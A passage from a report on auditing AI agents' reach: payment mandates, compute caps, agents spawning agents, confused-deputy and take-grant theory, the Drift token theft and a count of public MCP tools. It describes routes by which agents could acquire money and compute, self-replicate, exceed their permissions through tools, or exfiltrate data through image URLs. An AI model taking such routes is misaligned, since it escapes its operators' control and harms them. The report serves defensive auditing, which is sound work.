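BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival proposal, criticises AP2 for not recording who approved a mandate or which policy permitted it. The criticism uses terms from an older version of AP2 and is only partly right about the current one. If the user's own key signs the mandate, the signature identifies the person who approved it. But AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider sign with its own key. When it does, the signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. The standard mandate has no field for a company's policy.

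OpenAI's scheme authorises less at a time. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, a buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment company. That company returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the purchase. The allowance specifies the merchant, the checkout session, the currency, the maximum amount and an expiry time. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* documents the same kind of allowance and supports only one-time use. The maximum amount caps what one token can spend, but nothing in the token limits how many others the buyer's agent can obtain.

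| Quantity to record | AP2 open payment mandate | OpenAI allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | Yes, if the mandate sets one | Yes |
| Limit per period | Only for payments under this mandate | No, covers one purchase |
| Who can raise the limit | No | No |
| Whether the payment is reversible | No, but may name the payment method | No, the merchant handles refunds |
| Whether the agent can receive money | No | No |
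| Total across agents | No | No |

AP2 allows others to define new limits, so someone could add a combined limit for all of an owner's agents. Whoever enforced it would need to see every agent's payments.

Neither scheme covers access that the user gave the agent by other means. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the US standards agency NIST has seen people share too many credentials with agents. An agent that has its user's banking password can make a payment without a mandate. The auditor therefore has to compare the mandates with the bank's records and ask which passwords and card numbers the agent has seen.

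### What to record about compute

A cloud account normally has a quota, which limits how much it can run at once. For AI work, the important quota is usually the number of GPUs, the chips that run most large models. A quota limits the number of machines but not how long they run, so the auditor also needs the spending cap. Some caps stop the machines and others only send a warning email, which nobody may read over a weekend. If the price of a GPU is $p$ an hour, the quota is $q$ GPUs and the daily cap is $c$, the agent can use at most

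$$\min\left(24q,\;\frac{c}{p}\right)$$

GPU-hours a day. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

A daily cap on bills can miss long-term commitments. Suppose an agent reserves ten GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each. The bill is $480 a day, within a $500 cap, but the company running the agent now owes $175,200 over the year. The cap also misses machines the company already owns, because an agent can use an idle server without producing a bill.

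An agent's permission to create accounts or machines matters separately from the amount of compute it has. A new account may have its own quota, and a machine can keep running after the agent's access expires. Permission to start further agents can multiply its other resources. Suppose each agent can start one more every day, and each new agent receives its own $500 daily allowance. After ten days, a single agent has become 1,024 agents with a combined allowance of $512,000 a day. If they all share the first agent's allowance, the total is still $500 a day. The auditor should therefore record whether an agent can start others and where the new agents' money and permissions come from.

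### An example with forty agents

Suppose a company gives an agent $500 a day for cloud computing, and a GPU costs $2.50 an hour. The agent can buy 200 GPU-hours a day, enough to run about eight GPUs around the clock. If nobody reviews the bill for 30 days, the agent can spend $15,000 on 6,000 GPU-hours.

If the company has 40 such agents, the totals are 240,000 GPU-hours and $600,000. That is enough compute to run 333 GPUs for the whole month. If a copy of a large model needs eight GPUs, the agents could run about 41 copies at once.

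The company can reduce these totals without changing any agent's allowance. With weekly reviews, the agents could use at most 56,000 GPU-hours and $140,000 before anyone checked. A shared quota of 100 GPUs would cut the monthly maximum to 72,000 GPU-hours and $180,000, if the agents couldn't open new accounts. These figures also assume that the agents spend only their allowances and can't earn money or use somebody else's machines.

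### Evidence on agents obtaining resources

RepliBench (Black and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) included tasks on obtaining money and compute as part of a wider study of self-replication. Models at the time could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved considerably since, so an auditor shouldn't rely on identity checks to stop a current one.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) studied agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they did productive work, exchanged resources, supported one another temporarily and negotiated over access to opportunities. This suggests that agents can start acquiring resources without being told to accumulate them. But the researchers had designed environments in which resources were necessary and productive work was available, so the results don't show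 that an agent could open a real bank account or find a paying customer. Azarm and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary office work, but it used an isolated Linux machine, so it can't show this either.

Claims that an agent earns cryptocurrency to pay for its own operation need unusually good evidence. A public blockchain can show that money reached an address, but not whether the agent or a person controls that address. To establish that an agent supported itself, somebody would have to show that it found the work without help, controlled the money, paid for its own machine and model, and earned enough to cover its costs. If an agent earns $10 a day but its owner pays a $30 bill for running the model, it has some income but still depends on its owner.

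### Whether such small sums matter

Sums of this size are far from catastrophic. The 40 agents' $600,000 is less than a two-thousandth of the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. Their compute is also modest by the standards of AI development. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, a now-old model, in 2024, so the agents' 240,000 GPU-hours is roughly 9% of that training run.

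However, the price of a purchase doesn't limit the damage it can do. In the earlier example of an eight-digit PIN, a thousand rented machines could try every possibility in about 28 hours. At five cents an hour per machine, the attack would cost about $1,400, which one agent could afford with three days' allowance. The file protected by the PIN might contain details of a payroll worth far more. An auditor should therefore look for cheap purchases that would complete a harmful route, as well as report the total the agent can spend.

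Small sums can also add up across owners. With $15,000 each, about 93,000 agents could together spend $1.4 billion in a month. It seems unlikely that so many would misuse their money at the same time if their failures are independent. But many agents run on the same models, and Stein (2026) warns in *How are AI agents used?* that one faulty update could cause failures across many of them. Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, but describes the structural risks of large-scale deployment as mostly theoretical so far.

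A company can add up the spending of its own 40 agents but can't see what the other 93,000 spend. Payment networks and cloud companies are better placed to notice a sudden increase across many customers, if they can tell which transactions come from agents. PYMNTS reports that EMVCo may develop an indicator to show when an agent was involved in a card payment.

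## Why indirect permissions through third-party tools defeat the count

The wholesaler's auditor could estimate the loss through every route except the invoice-scanning service, which an outside company operates. An auditor who counts only the access a company has granted its agent will miss whatever the agent can do through services like this. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on computer security, starts from a similar problem. People combine separately written programs so that they can cooperate, and the programs then interfere with one another in ways nobody anticipated.

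### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define a permission as a program's right to act on something it can access directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a computer's password file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to communicate with him, and on her passing the text on.

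An agent's reach is the same as its authority if we count the people who act on its requests as well as the programs. An indirect permission is a power that somebody granted to something the agent can use, but not to the agent itself.

Miller and Shapiro think it is unclear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they see an enormous difference between the two. The wholesaler's agent, for example, has no permission to start a payment run, yet it could redirect $1.4 million through one. They also observe that permissions depend on which system you examine, while authority does not. Access to a customer's mailbox is a permission in the scanning company's records, but it doesn't appear in the list of tools that the wholesaler gave its agent. If a confidential contract leaks through the scanning service, the damage is the same whichever list the auditor started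 with.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of a program using its own rights on behalf of somebody who lacked them, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory contained the company's billing records.

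A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing information.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He also points out that the code for writing the output was correct until Tymshare added the licence, which made the code wrong without anyone changing it. Tymshare first let programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

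An MCP server with its own token can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the scanning service collects invoices from every employee's mailbox, and the agent tells it which attachment to scan. The agent has permission to read only one mailbox, but if it gives the service the reference number of a contract in the finance director's mailbox, the service fetches the contract and returns the text. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, predicts that networks of agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep has a commercial interest in that prediction, but any tool that combines its own credentials with a caller's instructions could become a confused deputy.

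### Whether a right can ever leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no single procedure can tell an auditor, for every system, whether the system's accounts and rules could ever allow a given account to obtain a given right.

They represent a system as a table of who has which rights to what, plus a list of commands that can change the table. In one of their examples, a program called Sam creates two files and lets another program, Joe, use them:

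| | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | Own | Own |
| Joe | Execute | Read |

The commands let an owner give anybody the right to read, write or execute a file, but not ownership of it. Only an owner can give out rights to a file, and no command can make Joe the owner of Sam's data file, so Joe can't pass his right to read it to a third program. If the system had one more command that let any reader of a file give others the right to read it, Joe could pass the right to anybody. In their terminology, a right leaks when a command enters it in a cell of the table that didn't already contain it.

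Sam and Joe's system is easy to analyse because it has only a few simple commands. Harrison and colleagues used Turing machines to show that no procedure works for every system. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a fixed set of instructions to read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

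The proof constructs an access system that imitates a given Turing machine. Each cell of the tape becomes an account, and each account owns the next one. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the account has over itself. The account for the cell that the machine is reading has another right over itself, which represents the machine's current state.

Suppose the machine is in state $q$ and reading the second cell, which contains $X$, and its instructions are to write $Y$, change to state $p$ and move left. The matching command removes the rights $X$ and $q$ from the second account, gives that account $Y$, and gives $p$ to the first account. The right that represents the final state therefore leaks only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always decide whether a right leaks could also decide whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible.

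It may still be possible to audit a particular system, as Harrison and colleagues emphasise. They compare their result with the fact that no procedure can determine whether any given grammar is ambiguous, although people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are not. They also found a procedure that works for systems in which each command makes only one change, but they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the 1976 proof of how hard that restricted problem is. If a system can't create new accounts or files, a procedure can always answer the question, but the time it needs probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

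Miller and Shapiro complain that many people wrongly take the theorem to mean that such questions are never decidable, and cite at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown them to be decidable. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners decide who may use their files. For one well-known scheme of this kind, they present an algorithm for deciding safety whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long.

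### A model in which the question is easy

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, took the opposite approach. They fixed a small set of rules, now known as the take-grant model, for which a computer can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, uses four rules:

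- *Take:* an account with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that the thing has.
- *Grant:* an account with the "grant" right over something can give it any right that the account has.
- *Create:* an account can create a new account or object and have any rights over it.
- *Remove:* an account can give up its own rights over something.

Suppose an agent has the take right over a calendar tool that can read a director's diary. The agent can then take the right to read the diary in one step.

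Now suppose the link points the other way, so the tool has the take right over the agent and the agent has no rights over the tool. The agent can still get access to the diary if the tool cooperates:

1. The agent creates a folder and gives itself the take and grant rights over it.
2. The tool takes the grant right over the folder from the agent.
3. The tool grants the folder its own right to read the diary.
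4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

An auditor who followed arrows only forwards from the agent would miss this route. Snyder's paper shows that in a system made up entirely of active accounts, one account can obtain another's right exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects them, whichever way each link points.

That condition assumes everybody cooperates. Snyder also analyses theft, in which the original holders of a right refuse to grant it to anyone, and calculates the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to spread. An auditor could use this number to decide which routes to examine first, putting a route that needs the agent and one carelessly designed tool ahead of one that needs five separate programs to misbehave.

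Information can also spread to users who have no right to read it. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) describes two users, Baker and Charlie, who share a mailbox file. Baker has no right to read Charlie's private file, but Charlie can copy its contents into the mailbox for Baker to read. Baker's copy won't reflect later changes to the file. Bishop and Snyder extended the take-grant model to cover these transfers and found that a computer can check for them in linear time too. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from this work.

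The take-grant rules are too simple to describe most real software exactly. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that the model can help find security flaws in existing computer systems, but only if it is extended.

Third-party tools are so hard to audit because nobody will give the auditor a complete description of the accounts, rights and rules. Both the impossibility theorem and the fast algorithms start from that description, so the theory doesn't explain the difficulty. Given the description, a laptop could calculate the answer almost immediately for a system with a few hundred accounts and simple rules. Different parts of the description are missing for different reasons.

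### Credentials that the caller cannot see

The list of tools that an MCP server sends to an agent doesn't include the server's own credentials. According to Rescorla, the scaffold normally doesn't notify the user when it calls a tool, so the user has little chance of spotting an unexpected source of information.

The comparison between the agent's configuration and its real permissions is the step that fails. The auditor can get an accurate list from the email service of what the agent's accounts may do, but the scanning service uses its own account, which a search for the agent's identities wouldn't find.

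Some of the missing evidence is in the company's own systems. The email service can usually list every outside program that holds a token for the company's mailboxes, and each program's permissions. The auditor should look up the tools' identities as well as the agent's, and connect each tool to everything its token allows. A harmless probe can then show whether the agent controls how the tool uses that access. For example, the auditor could put a test document in a mailbox that the agent can't read, and ask the scanning service for it through the agent's account.

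The tool may also have credentials for systems that belong to other companies. If the scanning company stores documents with a cloud provider and sends difficult pages to a transcription firm, the wholesaler has no record of either arrangement and can get that evidence only from the scanning company.

### Tokens that cover more than the task

A tool's stated purpose may not show what its token allows, even when the auditor knows the tool has one. A tool that schedules sales meetings might hold a token for the whole customer database, because the database offers no narrower permission or because the person who approved it clicked the first option. The comparison of permissions fails again if the auditor copies the tool's description. For an accurate comparison, the auditor needs to get the token's actual permissions from the service that issued it, and preferably test which records the token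 can open.

The theft of tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales, in August 2025 showed how much data one integration could expose. Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, describes how somebody used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The queries covered customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and one requested up to 10,000 cases.

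The report says only that the thieves exported data from "numerous" companies. Austin Larsen, one of its writers, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Record later quoted him as knowing of at least 700 victims. That is a stronger claim, but it comes from the same person, so it doesn't confirm the first.

Salesforce was only one of Drift's connections. CyberScoop reports that Drift could integrate with 58 third-party tools. Larsen and colleagues confirmed on 28 August that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

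The exported data could also give the thieves access to other systems. Larsen and colleagues found that they searched it for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. A customer who pasted a key into a support request had unknowingly connected Drift to their cloud account. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* traces a later theft, through another Salesforce integration called Gainsight, back to data from the Drift theft. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce instances potentially affected by the later theft.

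This kind of link would be impossible in the systems that Miller and Shapiro recommend, where a program can gain access to something new only if another program that already has access passes it on. They summarise the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". In such a system, copying a string of characters gives a program information but no access. An ordinary access token, however, works for whoever has a copy, so any text the agent can read might add a new arrow to the graph. An auditor can search the shared drive and support records for strings that look like keys, but must also search every system that those keys open.

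People outside the affected companies stole the tokens, and nothing suggests that the chat agent misused them. The case is still relevant to opportunity, because the tokens would have opened the same records for any program that had them. It also shows that limits on a token can work. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves could access only the Google Workspace accounts specifically connected to Drift.

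### Tools that change after approval

The operator of a remote tool can replace the program behind it at any time. The new version may have the same name, description and inputs, but send documents to a different company or use a token with wider permissions. The boundary that the auditor fixed then no longer describes the agent, and the schedule for repeating the audit depends on changes that the audited company may not hear about.

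Suppose an agent uses 12 third-party tools, and each tool's operator makes a change affecting the agent's reach about twice a year. That averages two changes a month. Under the formula for how long an audit stays accurate, a quarterly audit would be accurate only 17% of the time, even if the company itself changed nothing.

If the company runs the MCP server on its own machine, it can keep using a fixed version until someone has examined the next one. For a remote server, it can save a copy of the tool list and compare it with the current list every time the agent connects. This detects changes to tool names, descriptions and inputs, but not to the program behind them. For that, the auditor needs the server operator's signed record of which version is running, or a contract that requires notice before any change to credentials, permissions or subcontractors.

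A record of software versions would still not have shown that the compiler at Tymshare had gained a new permission, so the operator's notices need to cover changes to permissions as well as code.

### Browsers and code execution

Most tools have a description that suggests what they do, but a browser can visit any site and click any button, and a tool that runs code can do anything a program can. The auditor can't complete the access graph for these tools because there is no finite list of actions to draw arrows for.

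In an example from Stein, an agent might access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with an access token. If the company removes only the Drive tool, the list of tools is shorter but the agent can still open the files. Rescorla notes that agentic browsers such as ChatGPT Atlas let the model operate the browser as if it were the user at the keyboard. The agent can therefore do more or less whatever the user can on any site where the user is signed in.

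Even a browser that the agent uses only for reading can send information. SC Media's *How the ‘Lethal Trifecta’ sets the conditions for stealing data on command*, a column by an engineer at a vendor of authorisation software, points out that the web address of an embedded image can carry data in its parameters. When the browser requests the image, the host site receives the data.

An auditor can make the problem manageable by listing what limits the browser or program from outside, instead of what it can do. The list should include the sites where the browser is signed in, its saved passwords, the files and keys on the machine, and the network addresses the firewall lets it contact. If the firewall allows only the accounting system and the bank, the auditor can replace an endless list of actions with two arrows, one to each. If it allows the whole internet, the auditor should mark the browser's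 reach as unknown.

Miller and Shapiro show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its task. On a Unix system, a user can copy a file by giving a program the names of two files, but the program then needs access to every file the user might name. The user's command line can instead open the two files and pass the program only those open connections. This produces the same copy, and the program needs no access to other files. Similarly, an agent that has to summarise one web page could receive the page's contents from another program instead of using a signed-in browser.

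### Agents that call other agents

An agent may also use another agent as a tool. The wholesaler's agent might ask a supplier's agent to resend an invoice, and the supplier's agent might then ask a delivery company's agent for a receipt. Each new agent has credentials that the previous one lacks.

Anyone who read the code of Tymshare's compiler could see what it would do with a file name. A language model, however, interprets requests in ordinary language, and a slightly different wording may produce a different action. The auditor can't read the second agent's behaviour from its code, and so lacks the rules needed to calculate reach. The limit on skill can also become wrong. If the auditor assumed the skill of a competent system administrator, but the agent can get help from another agent that is far better at breaking into systems, the count will be too low.

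The best evidence would be an access audit of the second agent and a record of which requests it accepts from outsiders. Without them, the auditor should assume the agent may do anything its permissions allow. The second agent's owner should also log where each request originally came from. Otherwise, a payment that the wholesaler's agent requested through two intermediaries will appear in the bank's records as the last intermediary's work.

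Some tools let an agent change the graph. Stein's examples of published tools include one for configuring delegation to AI agents and another for configuring an agent's tool connections. An auditor who finds such a tool should assume that the agent already has every tool it could connect. Stein counted over 177,000 public tools, so the agent's total could be enormous unless the company keeps a list of approved servers and something outside the agent enforces it.

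### People who act on an agent's request

The wholesaler can test how its own clerks respond to the agent's emails, but it has much less influence over people who work for tool operators and suppliers. If the agent emails the scanning company's help desk from the wholesaler's address and asks for access to another folder, a helpful employee may grant it, and the wholesaler's records would show only one ordinary email.

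The estimate of size and detection is unreliable here because the auditor doesn't know what the employee can grant or whether anyone would notice. The relevant evidence would be the operator's written procedure for such requests, ideally including a call to a known phone number, and a log showing whether staff follow it.

Harrison and colleagues recommend removing "reliable" parties from the table of access rights before asking whether a right can leak, because the answer is trivial if the right's owner is free to give it away. An auditor who leaves a help desk out of the graph is likewise treating its staff as reliable. The report should name every person or department the auditor has removed, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on their reliability.

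### How much a first-step audit misses

Suppose an agent has 12 tools, each tool can use five outside services, and each of those services can use five more. If none of them overlap, the agent can directly or indirectly reach

$$12 + (12\times 5) + (12\times 5\times 5) = 12+60+300 = 372$$

points on the graph. An auditor who lists only the agent's tools sees 12 of them, or about 3%. Listing every service that the tools use directly raises this to 72 points, or 19%. Most of the graph lies at the last step, which is the furthest from any record that the company keeps.

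The true share depends heavily on how much the tools' services overlap, and many tools run on the same few cloud providers. If all 12 tools used the same five services, the total would be 42 points ($12+5+25$), and the first-step audit would cover 29% of them. But a failure at one shared service could affect every tool at once.

The 3% also doesn't measure the share of possible harm. Most of the 372 services may only do low-risk tasks such as checking a postcode or converting a currency, while one of the 12 visible tools may control all the company's money. Equally, the most dangerous account may be at the third step. The count would be the same in either case. In practice the auditor would know about only the 12 tools, not the 372 services, and could honestly report only "at least 12", with no upper limit.

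### Reporting an interval

Unlike the number of services, the possible loss often has an upper limit that the auditor can establish. The auditor should therefore report a range, from the loss possible through routes the audit has confirmed to the loss that nothing under the company's control would prevent.

Let $C$ be the confirmed links, $A$ the assumed links, and $W$ a set of worst-case links that connect every unknown tool to anything that the company can't show to be separate from it. If $R$ gives everything the agent can reach through a set of links and $V$ gives the largest loss from those things, then

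$$V(R(C))\;\le\;\text{true possible loss}\;\le\;V(R(C\cup A\cup W))$$

The inequality holds because extra links can only add to what the procedure counts as reachable. It also requires the company's checks to work as the auditor believes they do.

The upper end corresponds to what Miller and Shapiro call a conservative bound. In general, nobody can predict whether a program will gain access to something, but a conservative bound can show either that it won't or that it might. An auditor can calculate this bound from the arrangement of permissions alone, and can lower it by accounting for how some of the programs behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority that cover both kinds of bound, for a small programming language. Nobody seems to have done the same for agents and their tools.

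For the wholesaler, the lower end is the confirmed $1.46 million. Suppose its bank accounts hold $2.6 million, customers will pay in another $1.6 million during the week, and the bank allows no overdraft. The company then can't lose more than $4.2 million in cash that week, whatever the scanning service can do. The auditor can report a possible cash loss of between $1.46 million and $4.2 million. Purchases on credit and disclosures of confidential records need separate intervals, because the bank balance doesn't limit either.

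The interval separates the access that the company knows about from the access it can't rule out, which a single figure would combine. It doesn't express a probability, and its midpoint has no special meaning. If the wholesaler withdraws the agent's permission to edit bank details, the lower end falls from $1.46 million to $60,000. The upper end stays at $4.2 million, because the wholesaler knows no more about the scanning service than before. A report that gave only the confirmed figure would show an improvement of 96%, and the owners might reasonably think they had almost solved the problem.

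Suppose the auditor then finds that the scanning service has no credentials for the bank, accounting system or payroll service, and can only return text to the agent. If it was the only unknown tool, the upper end falls to $360,000, made up of the agent's own payments and the assumed route to the payroll. This excludes anything people might do at the agent's request. The agent's access hasn't changed this time, but the new information has reduced the estimate of the highest possible loss by more than 90%.

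### Disclosure, narrower tokens and worst-case assumptions

Operators could supply much of the missing graph by publishing what their tools can do. A useful disclosure would list the tool's credentials for the customer's systems, the permissions attached to each, the other companies and agents the tool calls, and the date of the last change. MCP already lets servers attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only", but under the standard, software shouldn't rely on hints from untrusted servers. EU data-protection law offers a partial precedent, since a company that processes personal data for another needs that company's authorisation before it brings in further processors. But this rule covers only personal data, and an agent can do damage through a tool without touching personal data.

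In the example with 372 points, we would see only 19% of the graph even if all 12 operators disclosed all their connections. The 60 services behind them would have to disclose theirs too, and some might refuse for commercial reasons or because the list would help an attacker. Rescorla describes AI deployments as systems of "mutually suspicious" parties, any one of which can make the whole system misbehave. An operator's statement is therefore evidence of an assumed link, which the auditor still needs to confirm with a test or a record from the other side.

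Operators may also make honest mistakes. When Google published its report on Drift on 26 August, Salesloft, which makes Drift, had indicated that customers without the Salesforce integration weren't affected. Two days later, Google extended its warning to every integration. If Salesloft needed time to work out what its own tokens had exposed, a short disclosure form is unlikely to be complete.

Narrow, short-lived tokens require less trust, because the company can check them in its own systems. If the scanning service's token covers only a folder of invoices, the auditor can remove the arrows to every other folder without knowing anything about the scanning company. Hardy's remedy was a stronger version of this, called a capability. The customer would pass the compiler one object that both identified the output file and gave permission to write to it, so the compiler could not use its own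 licence by mistake. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject the common objection that nobody can revoke such permissions afterwards.

A short token lifetime doesn't reliably limit access, because many services issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token that the program can exchange for a new access token. Anyone who has both can keep renewing the access. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds on 20 August, 12 days after the thieves first used them. An auditor should record the lifetime of the refresh token, which may last for months. Narrow tokens are also somewhat less convenient for the company, and they limit only what a tool can do in the company's own systems, without revealing what credentials it holds elsewhere.

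Treating every unknown tool as the worst case requires no cooperation, and it produces a valid upper limit if the auditor includes every harmful outcome. But if "worst case" means that the tool can do anything, every agent with a browser gets the same result, and the company can't tell which one to fix first. Miller and Shapiro similarly criticise earlier security researchers for assuming that all programs are hostile. Those researchers got safe answers but overlooked programs that enforce security, and wrongly concluded that some policies were impossible to enforce.

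The worst-case assumption works better when the company first puts verifiable limits around the tool. A bank that rejects payments above $2,000 limits an unknown tool as effectively as a known one. So does a firewall that allows a tool to contact only one address, though the auditor must then examine what is at that address. For the wholesaler, the easiest improvement is probably to restrict the scanning service's token to one folder and ask the scanning company about the rest. Until the company answers, the auditor should leave the upper end at $4.2 million.

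## What has been measured so far

Nobody seems to have published access audits of a large number of deployed agents, so there are no figures for how many could redirect a payment run or read a director's mailbox. The closest substitute is a count of the tools available to agents. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools that developers published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026.

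### Counting public tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), and added servers from a registry called Smithery. The search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard anything that was only documentation or unrelated code, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers with about nine tools each.

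The same model then sorted the tools by what they do:

- *Perception* tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets.
- *Reasoning* tools analyse data or ideas, for example by working through a biomedical question.
- *Action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

It also separated narrow tools, which work in a constrained environment such as a single company's service, from general tools, which give the agent an open-ended environment such as a web browser or a computer that can run any code.

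To check the results, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Narrow and general tools were harder to tell apart. Six people labelled servers, and their labels matched the model's only 72% of the time, so the figures for general tools are less reliable.

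Stein estimated the stakes of each tool from the kind of work it supports. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes survey answers from workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100. Stein matched the tools to tasks in the database and those tasks to occupations, then treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

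This method measures the importance of the occupation a tool supports, which can differ a lot from the damage the tool could do. For example, medical tools support a high-stakes occupation, but the ones in the data typically do things like process images and can't authorise prescriptions. The method can also underrate a tool's potential for harm, which is more worrying. The wholesaler's tool for updating supplier records would probably count as clerical work, although it can change where $1.4 million a week goes.

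Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more high-stakes action tools than the overall pattern predicted. That pattern is weak, though, because Stein's fitted curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. Outside finance, the high-stakes servers included ones for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and generating legal documents.

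### The shift towards action

A published tool may have no users, so Stein also collected monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. These covered 3,854 of the servers, or about a fifth. The most popular tools differ a lot from the typical published tool:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
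| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The share for general tools rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of downloads of general servers involved action tools. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

The growth of general tools matters more to an auditor than the growth of action tools as a whole, because a general tool's description doesn't show what the tool will be used to do. Stein notes that a browser can download both the files a task needs and malware. A narrow tool that sends cryptocurrency is also dangerous, but its description shows roughly what it does.

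The share of action tools rose even faster on official servers, those from registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google. It went from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists alone can't explain the trend. These companies published only about 5% of the tools, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

About 90% of downloads were of servers mainly for software development and other IT work, compared with 5% for business management, finance and customer service. This probably overstates programming's share, because programmers are the people most likely to install tools from these registries. The IT share was about 80% on Smithery, which also records the use of some servers that run remotely.

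### What a download leaves out

A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent ever called its tools. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because a company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for each job can install the same server hundreds of times. The counts usually miss people who add a ready-made connector to a chatbot or use a server that runs on somebody else's machine. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

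The registries also count downloads of whole servers, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose two servers have 100 downloads each. One offers two reading tools, and the other controls a browser and offers two reading tools and 18 action tools. They add 200 and 2,000 uses to the total, so action tools make up 82% of all use (1,800 of 2,200), even if everyone who installed the servers only read web pages. Part of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come from popular servers that bundle many action tools. The upward trend seems believable, since Stein traces it to tools for controlling browsers and computers, but 65% is a poor estimate of how often agents act.

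The data don't include permissions. If two companies install the same accounting server, one with a read-only token and the other with an administrator's token, the installations appear as two identical downloads. Stein also took each tool's function from its published description, and nobody tested whether the tools did anything beyond what was described.

The study also misses changes to existing servers. Stein collected each description once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. If a server from early 2025 gained a payment tool that December, the study wouldn't include the tool.

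Private tools are probably the largest omission. If the wholesaler wrote its own tools for the bank and the supplier records, and used the scanning service remotely, its agent would not appear in the data. Stein therefore describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. This holds for the variety of actions available to agents in general, but not for any particular agent, which may have none of these tools.

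Public tools can still give early warning of what ordinary users will get. Someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did so that August.

This advantage may not last. Stein found signs that AI coding agents had helped write 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents start to write tools as they need them without ever publishing them, a count of public tools will miss most of the growth.

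### A trial with financial authorities

Stein tested one use for the count in a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. The project was part of a continuing collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Regulators wanted to know whether agents would make risky transactions easier, particularly in cryptocurrency, which has less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a payment.

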